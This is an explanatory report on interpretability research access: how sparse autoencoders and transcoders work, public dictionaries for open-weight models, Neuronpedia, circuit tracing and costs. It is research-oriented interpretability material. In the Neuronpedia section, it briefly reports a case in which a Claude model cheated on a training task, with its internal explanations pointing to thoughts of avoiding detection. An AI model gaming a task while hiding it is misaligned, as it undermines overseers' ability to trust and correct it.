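# Who can look inside frontier AI models: interpretability access for developers and for outside researchers

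## How a model's internals are studied, and what access each step needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Much current work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

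Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. A researcher with enough computing power can therefore inspect every number inside Gemma. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model, such as Claude or Gemini, only through the developer's service, which takes in text and sends text back. Only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can inspect Claude's weights.

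### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from it, called activations. Activations change with every token, while the weights used to compute them stay the same from one text to the next. In the usual design, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the main list of numbers that runs from layer to layer. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number.

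Researchers first tried to interpret models neuron by neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A researcher who saw only that this neuron was active would not know which of the four was in the input.

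The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues explored with very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature is a property of the text that a network represents. According to the hypothesis, a network with d dimensions can store many more than d features if each has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. More than d directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. The interference stays tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once.

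The hypothesis is not settled. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that their results on its geometry would carry over. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough dimensions for all its features. If the feature directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons, each neuron still responds to several features. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. On both accounts, researchers looking for features need to consider directions in general, not only those that match single neurons.

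### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a long list of such directions from a larger model's activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, use the standard form. With simplified symbols it reads:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers. The encoder E turns it into M numbers, where M is much larger than n; in *Gemma Scope 2*, M ranges from about 16,000 to a million. The function σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of the M numbers to zero. One common rule, TopK, keeps only the K largest. Another, JumpReLU, sets to zero every number below a threshold, which is learned separately for each position. The decoder D adds up the directions that correspond to the remaining nonzero numbers and produces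 x̂, a copy of x. The columns of D form the dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, to distinguish it from the features the model is thought to have. The vectors b and c are constant offsets.

Training adjusts all of this to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the latents that are not zero, and λ is the price of each one. (*Gemma Scope 2* mostly uses a variant that penalises departures from a target count, and a TopK SAE needs no such penalty because its rule fixes the count.)

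A made-up example shows how the terms work against each other. Suppose a model has four numbers per token, and at the word "Paris" they are (2.9, 3.4, 2.0, 0.9). A dictionary of eight latents sets five to zero and gives the other three these values:

| Latent | Value | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French places | 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0, 0) |
| Capital cities | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
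| Travel writing | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Sum | | | (2.8, 3.4, 2.0, 1.0) |

The copy is off by 0.1 in two places, so the squared error is 0.02. If λ is 0.05, three active latents add 0.15, for a loss of 0.17. A fourth latent that removed the error would raise the loss to 0.20, so training pushes towards the slightly wrong copy with three. The calculation doesn't use the names in the table. Training produces only directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what they stand for.

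Copies of real activations are also inexact, sometimes enough to matter. Researchers measure the error by replacing the original activations with the copy and checking how much worse the model predicts text. When OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, Sharkey and colleagues report, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing. The same model can also yield different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same text, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that reappear carry most of the signal for reconstruction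 and prediction, which makes the disagreement less damaging. Still, the absence of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE. An SAE learns to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder learns to approximate an MLP's output from the MLP's input. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers become linear, so the researcher can calculate how much one latent contributed to another. McDougall and colleagues consider transcoders particularly useful for this kind of tracing.

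### From recorded activations to a tested label

The first step is to run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations. McDougall and colleagues recorded the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer, using text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text. For the chat versions, they took public collections of user prompts and had Gemma write the replies. The choice of text affects what the dictionary contains. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally have no good latent for refusing harmful requests, but SAEs trained on chat-formatted text do. Training for *Gemma Scope 2* uses 4,096 activation vectors per step and takes 50,000 steps, or about 205 million vectors, just to bring the sparsity penalty to full strength.

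The next step, training the dictionary, does not require the model. The loss contains only x and the SAE's parameters, so a person with only the recordings could do it. An exception is end-to-end fine-tuning, a short optional phase that also adjusts the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. This phase requires gradients from the model (measures of how the output would shift with small changes to internal values).

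Researchers must then label the latents in the dictionary. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. A latent that is never active cannot be labelled, and in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active on this sample, compared with 1% on text closer to the training data.

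For each remaining latent, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, generated a description from 40 short passages with the active tokens marked. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The label depends on which passages are used. Those with the highest activation give a precise label that fits weaker cases badly, while a sample from the whole range can give a label too broad to be informative.

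A label is a guess until someone tests it on other text. In the older method, simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the latent will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. They compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

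Few labels pass these tests when the standard is strict. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) labelled ordinary SAEs for four models of about a billion parameters each, and 4% to 10% of the labels passed its threshold for clarity. A plausible label can also result from the choice of example text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators read very different meanings into the same direction, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

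All of this evidence is correlational. It links a latent to certain texts but does not establish that the model uses the latent. To test this, a researcher changes values inside the model while it is running and watches the output. The researcher can set a latent to zero (ablation), raise it (steering), or copy activations in from another text (patching). For example, if the researcher copies activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carried information about the country. Such experiments can also reveal effects that are not evident from a latent's label. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

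### Levels of access

The steps require different levels of access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access using terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and studying outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as next-token probabilities or neuron activations. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). A person with "de facto white-box" access can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. The paper treats code, documentation and training data separately, as outside-the-box access. Downloading an open-weight model therefore gives white-box access, but not necessarily access to its training data.

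Other papers define the access levels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a grey-box investigator the logs and prompts of a deployed system but none of its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places observing activations under grey-box access and changing them under white-box access. This last distinction is the useful one for dictionary work, because labelling a latent requires only observing activations, while testing whether the model uses the latent requires changing them.

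| Step | What a person must hold | Lowest access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations | Live activations in bulk, from the weights or from an interface; enough architecture detail to pick a layer and component; suitable text, though not the original training text | Grey-box |
| Train an SAE or transcoder | The recordings (for a transcoder, a component's inputs and outputs) | None beyond the recordings |
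| Check the copy by splicing it in | The dictionary, live activations and permission to write values back | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Collect the texts that activate each latent | The dictionary, text and the activations on that text | Grey-box, or none if recordings exist |
| Write a label | The collected texts, with the latent's values | None |
| Score the label on new text | The label, and new texts with the latent's values | Grey-box, or none if recordings exist |
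| Change a latent and watch the output | The dictionary, live activations and permission to write values back | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Trace steps between layers | Transcoders, architecture details, and weights or an interface that can run the calculation | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Look up existing labels | Only the finished, labelled dictionary | None |

Every step that involves the model requires more than black-box access. Grey-box access is often insufficient too, because it may provide only next-token probabilities. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability among the techniques that this form of access rules out.

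### Why a dictionary fits only one model

Outside researchers cannot directly apply a dictionary from an open model to a closed one, because a dictionary lists directions in the activation space of one model, usually at one layer. Ognev and colleagues note that models differ in width, architecture, tokenization and the scale of their activations. A difference in width alone prevents direct transfer, because an encoder built for vectors of 2,000 numbers cannot accept vectors of 3,000. Even when the widths match, there is no reason to expect a direction that represents French places in one model to represent them in the other.

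Researchers can fit a map from one model's activations to another's, but they need activations from both models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family and used them to transfer whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The transferred SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because an SAE from a narrower model covers only part of the wider model's activation space. SAEs transferred from Gemma 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. For one pair of models, starting from a transferred SAE saved 30% to 50% of the computing needed to train a good SAE on the larger model.

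Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four models from different families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. They could then freeze the dictionary and attach a model not used in its training, with about 98% of the reconstruction quality of an SAE made for that model alone. Many labels carried over, but the latents' effects on output did so less well, with correlations of about 0.5 between models. Nobody has yet tried the method on models much larger than one or two billion parameters. Attaching a new model also requires training an encoder and decoder on its activations, so outsiders cannot attach a closed model if they cannot record its activations.

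## Open dictionaries and the platforms that host them

A dictionary is of little use to someone who cannot run the model it was trained on, so public releases are mostly for open-weight models. The people who train a dictionary usually upload its encoder and decoder to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Anyone who downloads those files and the model can see which latents are active on their own text. Some releases also include labels for the latents, or the passages on which each latent is most active.

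Many of the older public dictionaries are for very small models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, lists several for GPT-2 Small, including one from OpenAI. Two suites from 2024 covered more capable models. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* introduced Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 family, along with demos that people could use without writing code. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B.

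According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Google and OpenMOSS suites both contain transcoders as well as SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Google trained on proprietary text, while OpenMOSS, at Fudan, used the public SlimPajama dataset, so outside researchers can repeat only the OpenMOSS training on the same data. According to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page, OpenMOSS then released Llama Scope R1 in February 2025, for a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

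### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025. It covers all ten models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a pretrained version, which continues whatever text it receives, and an instruction-tuned version for chat. In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues called Gemma Scope 2 the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that they knew of, with more than a trillion trained parameters in total.

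The contents are much the same for every model:

| Component | Layers | Widths | Target number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | All | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAEs, wider choice | Four | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | All | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders, wider choice | Four | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four, taken together | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1m | 50, 150 |
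| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B models only) | All, taken together | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

A dictionary's width is its number of latents. Each layer has 12 SAEs, which cover three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) at two widths and two levels of sparsity. Each layer also has eight transcoders, in two designs. The four layers with a wider choice are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, and only the residual stream has SAEs with a million latents.

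A broad latent in one dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a wider dictionary, an effect known as feature splitting. In tests on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed activations better when they were wider or had more active latents, but neither change significantly affected how well a language model could label the latents. They note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, so the choice of SAE depends partly on the task.

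McDougall and colleagues recommend a residual-stream SAE with 64k or 256k latents for most purposes, with 30 to 60 active at a time. For tracing steps between layers, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests 16k transcoders, because wider ones can require a very large amount of computing.

Two changes to the training address known faults in SAEs. Google used Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over some of the cases that a broader latent should cover, so the broader one is inactive where a user would expect it to be active. Matryoshka training makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations without the rest, which favours broad latents there. The second change, a penalty on frequent activation, addresses latents that are active on so much text that they are hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues found that with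 this penalty they could eliminate every latent active more than 10% of the time.

For one combination of width and sparsity in the wider set, Google also released dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values. Outside researchers can use them to test whether such dictionaries share only some of their latents on Gemma 3, as Paulo and Belrose found on Llama.

The crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture features that a model spreads over several layers, since a single-layer SAE captures only part of such a feature. A crosscoder learns from the joined activations of several layers. Each of its latents reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder similarly approximates the outputs of all the MLPs from their inputs. Its decoder has a block of parameters for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers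 roughly quadruples the number of parameters. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized these models from trained single-layer ones, leaving out latents that closely resembled one already taken from an earlier layer.

Google made the SAEs for the chat models by further training the pretrained models' SAEs on conversations. A researcher can therefore compare a chat SAE directly with the one it came from, which is useful for studying what chat training changed inside the model.

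Google DeepMind said in the announcement that it had deprioritised basic research on SAEs but still hoped the suite would be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues were more interested in testing SAEs on practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour or finding out whether a model pursues a hidden goal, than in new SAE designs. Their open problems also include whether SAEs do better than simple baselines, including methods that need no access to internals.

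### Dictionaries for larger models

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a suite of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026 for seven of its own models, which range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The two largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token. The suite covers every layer of every model, but only the residual stream. All the SAEs are TopK SAEs that keep 50 or 100 latents active, with widths from 32k to 128k.

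A complete set of SAEs can be larger than the model. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and its activation vectors have 5,120 numbers. An SAE for one layer has 16 times as many latents, about 82,000, so its encoder and decoder together hold about 840 million parameters. The SAEs for all 64 layers have about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model. Users rarely need all of them at once and can download the SAE for a single layer.

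The Qwen team used the suite to correct faults in its models. In one case a model received an English prompt and mixed Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on the answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it while the model wrote, after which the answer stayed in English. The formula for this kind of steering is

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation vector, d is the latent's direction and α is the strength. A positive α amplifies the latent and a negative α suppresses it. In the made-up "Paris" example from the previous section, removing the latent for French places means subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The activations change from (2.9, 3.4, 2.0, 0.9) to (1.1, 1.0, 2.0, 0.9), and the model's remaining layers work from the new numbers. The Chinese-language case is a single illustration, and it gives no rate at which the method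 succeeds.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper by outside researchers, criticises the *Qwen-Scope* suite for concentrating on base models, when people mostly use the instruction-tuned ones, and for using training data that is not public. The paper's own SAEs are for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. They were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset.

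Qwen3.5-27B is the only instruction-tuned model in *Qwen-Scope*, but the team trained its SAEs on pretraining text too. This may limit their value for safety research, since Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on such text tend to lack a good latent for refusal. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, similarly reported in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that SAEs trained on web text for Llama 3 8B produced interesting latents that were less useful in chat. The company conjectured that many latents that affect behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, which web text lacks.

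Goodfire has also released dictionaries for much larger models than Google or Alibaba have. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers a model with 70 billion parameters. In 2025 the company released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. A search in late 2026 found no larger model with a public dictionary. One SAE is for general reasoning and the other for mathematics, and both are far narrower in scope than the Google and Qwen suites, which have SAEs for every layer.

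Few outsiders can run R1, so Goodfire uploaded databases of the passages on which each latent is most active, according to its *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Someone with an ordinary computer can read these passages and label the latent, but testing whether R1 uses it still requires running R1.

Goodfire's own steering tests show why that second step is worth having, because they revealed two effects that nobody could have predicted from the passages alone. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering R1 from the start of its chain of thought failed, and that steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's chains of thought in English begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the opening as part of the prompt. When Goodfire steered some latents very strongly, R1 unexpectedly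 went back to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen either effect in models that don't reason in this way, and it had not yet studied how common the effects are.

The company has since trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the model's activations and steering its chain of thought while it runs, but offers no dictionary for download.

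Individuals have produced dictionaries for mid-sized models. Andy Arditi released SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in September 2025, and Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page gives their width as 131k. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, from an individual's account on Hugging Face, has an SAE for each of that model's 64 layers. Its creator used 110 million tokens of programming text per SAE and wanted the latents for training a draft model. The suite would probably be of little use to researchers studying deception or refusal, but it shows that one person can cover every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model if the subject is narrow enough.

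### What Neuronpedia offers

Most of these dictionaries are large files of numbers, but Neuronpedia makes many of them readable in a web browser. The organisation Decode runs the site and also maintains SAELens, a widely used library for training and running SAEs. Johnny Lin and David Chanin write for the site's blog, and Chanin leads the development of SAELens.

Each hosted dictionary has a page with its technical details. For one dictionary in Llama Scope R1, Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* page lists the layer (23), the site (the residual stream), the number of latents (32,768), the sparsity rule (JumpReLU) and the training text. From there a visitor can open a latent's page, which shows its label and examples of text that activates it. Visitors can also search the labels by keyword across a release, a model or the whole site.

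Other functions require Neuronpedia to run the model on its own computers. With "search via inference", a visitor enters a text and the site returns the latents that are active on it. Visitors can also steer some models by raising or lowering a latent, then read the changed output. Researchers can do these things in bulk through an API.

Someone without a GPU can therefore form a hypothesis about a latent, try it on new text and test how the latent affects the output, without downloading a model. This works only where Neuronpedia has enabled these functions. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets visitors browse and search labels, but live inference is off, and visitors have to ask the team for it. According to Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, labels and inference for gpt-oss-20b were available first, and steering was due some days later.

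Visitors also depend on existing dictionaries. To study a layer, model or kind of text that nobody has covered, a researcher has to record activations and train an SAE on their own or rented computers. The smallest projects can run in Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers, and both Google DeepMind and the SAELens developers provide Colab tutorials.

The labels on such platforms are not always reliable. When Goodfire had Claude label its Llama 3 8B dictionary, Claude often mislabelled the latents with the most influence on the output. Many of these are active on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token itself instead of the information about the context that the model stores there. A keyword search would miss a latent labelled this way, even if it had a large effect on the behaviour in question.

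Hosted access can also end. In 2024 Goodfire opened a demo website where anyone could chat with Llama 3 8B and adjust its latents. Before the launch, it filtered out a significant portion of the latents it considered harmful, and it invited safety researchers to request access to them. Goodfire deprecated the demo and the programming interface in February 2026. After such a change, researchers who relied on the website have to find a replacement unless they have already downloaded a dictionary and its model.

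In May 2026 Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explain that NLAs translate activations directly into text, so there is no list of latents to label. Anthropic developed the method and used it on Claude. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the explanations pointed to thoughts about avoiding detection. The public demo on Neuronpedia covers layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Outsiders can therefore try the method and read Anthropic's code, but they can't repeat the experiment on Claude.

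### Open tools for circuit tracing

Looking up latents one at a time does not explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for explaining this, along with an open library called circuit-tracer. The library runs a prompt through a model that has transcoders and calculates how much each active latent contributes to latents in later layers and to the next token. The result is an attribution graph, where the points are latents and the lines are contributions. A full graph is too large to read, so the library prunes it to the latents that matter most for one predicted token.

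Anthropic's circuit-tracer library works only for models with suitable transcoders, so graphs for Gemma 3 depend on both the library and the transcoders in Google's Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia could offer these graphs after the release of circuit-tracer 0.3.1, which Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin worked on. Visitors to the site can generate a graph without installing anything.

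The type of transcoder affects how readable the graph is. McDougall and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with separate transcoders for each layer on Gemma 3 1B, using the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which ends partway through an abbreviation for the model to complete. The cross-layer transcoders accounted for a given share of the influence on the answer with fewer latents. Adding a skip connection, a direct linear path from a transcoder's input to its output, improved both types. It leaves the latents to represent only the nonlinear part of the MLP's computation.

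Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. For Gemma 3 27B, researchers have to use one transcoder per layer, which produces larger circuit graphs. Outsiders therefore have the most readable form of circuit tracing for the models with the simplest behaviour. *Qwen-Scope* and Goodfire's two SAEs for DeepSeek R1 contain no transcoders, so they don't support this kind of graph.

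### How far the releases reach

| Release | Largest model covered | Who produced it | Labels and examples | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | 8B | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Hosted on Neuronpedia | Described as open source |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | 70B | Goodfire | Formerly through Goodfire's own interface | Described as open source |
| Goodfire's DeepSeek R1 SAEs (2025) | 671B | Goodfire | Databases of top passages; a few named latents | Described as open source |
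| gpt-oss-20b SAEs (2025) | 20B | Andy Arditi | Automatic labels on Neuronpedia | Public files |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | 27B | Google DeepMind | Hosted on Neuronpedia | CC-BY-4.0 |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | 35B | Alibaba's Qwen team | Hosted on Neuronpedia, without live inference | Qwen's own licence |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (2026) | 27B | An individual | Scores for each latent, for use in coding | Public files |

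CC-BY-4.0 allows anyone to reuse and change the Gemma dictionaries, including commercially, if they credit Google. Qwen instead refers users to its own licence.

The models in the table are well behind the frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek R1 and about 100 times as many as Gemma 3 27B. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) places it just behind two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on many benchmarks. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, and they take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Outsiders with enough hardware can therefore record activations from a model nearly as capable as those two, but none of the dictionaries in the table works with it. The largest model in the table, DeepSeek R1, dates from January 2025.

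Companies produced most of the large suites, and their choices determine much of what other researchers can study. Google and Alibaba each built suites for their own models, using text they do not share. Goodfire chose models from Meta and DeepSeek, and it has published dictionaries for some of the models it has worked on but not for Kimi K2 Thinking. University groups and individuals can choose models more freely, as they did with the SAEs for Qwen3's instruction-tuned models, but their suites in the table cover models of at most 27 billion parameters. They also have to wait for a developer to release the weights. Arditi could train SAEs on gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI had released its weights, but he did not have that access to the models behind ChatGPT.

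## What a dictionary for a frontier-size model costs

Kimi K3 may lack a public dictionary partly because its weights are only a few months old, but cost is another likely reason. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google's suite of dictionaries for Gemma 2, that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite limits research outside industry. For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders would first need permission. Whether cost or permission is the bigger obstacle depends on how much a dictionary would cost to train.

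### What Google's suites took

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing to train their suite of SAEs as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications), so the suite took more than 6 × 10²². The main release has over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity, and Google trained each on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens.

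Google also saved about 22 petabytes (20 pebibytes) of activations to disk. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. A token is stored as a single whole number, but its activations at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 14 kilobytes, so the activations for 8 billion tokens at that site fill about 110 terabytes.

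Google stored the activations because it trained several SAEs on each set. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. The disks also have to be fast, because training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second.

Research papers often report much smaller runs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains SAEs on 500 million tokens from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers models up to Llama 3.1 70B, but with only 5 million tokens of text and four latents for each number in the activation vector. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) is closer to what a frontier model would need. It describes SAEs with about a million (2²⁰) latents for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each trained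 on about 3.2 billion tokens.

### An estimate for a trillion-parameter model

None of these figures gives the price of a dictionary for a model near the frontier. The estimate below is a new calculation for this report, based on assumed prices, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

A research group might want to train SAEs on an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The model has 61 layers and activation vectors of 7,168 numbers. The group wants one residual-stream SAE per layer, with 2²⁰ latents each, trained on 8 billion tokens.

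Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition:

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁰

Training an SAE takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because calculating the gradients costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The encoder and the decoder each have 7,168 × 2²⁰ parameters, so one layer takes:

6 × (2 × 7,168 × 2²⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁰

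The total for one layer is about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. To cover all 61 layers, the group runs the model once and trains 61 SAEs, which takes about 4.5 × 10²² operations. Google used more than that in 2024 on models of at most 27 billion parameters, because it trained so many SAEs.

This estimate assumes that each GPU rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Lieberum and colleagues reached about 51% of peak on Google's own chips. One layer would then take about 860 GPU-hours and cost about $2,600, and the full set would take about 31,000 GPU-hours and cost about $93,000.

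The cost is proportional to the number of tokens, and researchers have made different choices:

| Tokens per SAE | Who used this number | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion | *SAE Interprets MoE* | 340 GPU-hours, $1,000 | 12,000 GPU-hours, $37,000 |
| 8 billion | Lieberum and colleagues, for most widths | 860 GPU-hours, $2,600 | 31,000 GPU-hours, $93,000 |
| 16 billion | Lieberum and colleagues, for SAEs with 2²⁰ latents | 1,700 GPU-hours, $5,100 | 62,000 GPU-hours, $186,000 |

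A frontier model may also need a wider dictionary. Training one with 16 million latents, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, on 8 billion tokens would cost about $25,000 for one layer and about $1.5 million for all 61 layers.

At 8 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 1 terabyte of GPU memory. Holding them requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, which in practice means two servers with eight GPUs each. An SAE for one layer has 15 billion parameters, and training it takes about 240 gigabytes of memory for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The group can train it on the same servers after recording the activations. With 16 GPUs, one layer takes a little over two days and all 61 take about 80 days.

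For a group that rents its disks, storage can cost more than computing. At 16 bits per number, the activations from one layer fill about 115 terabytes, and those from all 61 fill 7 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $2,300 a month for one layer and $140,000 for all 61. The group could instead run the model again for each layer, shuffle the activations in a small buffer and discard them after use. This would raise the total from 31,000 to about 52,000 GPU-hours and add about $64,000 in computing costs, less than half the cost of storing all 61 layers for one month. Google reached the opposite conclusion, but Lieberum and colleagues note that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure.

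A real project would cost more than this estimate, which covers one successful training run per layer, at one site and one sparsity level. A suite like Gemma Scope, with three sites per layer and about five sparsity levels, would take roughly 15 times as much training, or about $1.4 million. The estimate also leaves out failed runs and salaries. Mixture-of-experts models can be hard to run efficiently, so 40% of peak speed may be optimistic for the recording step.

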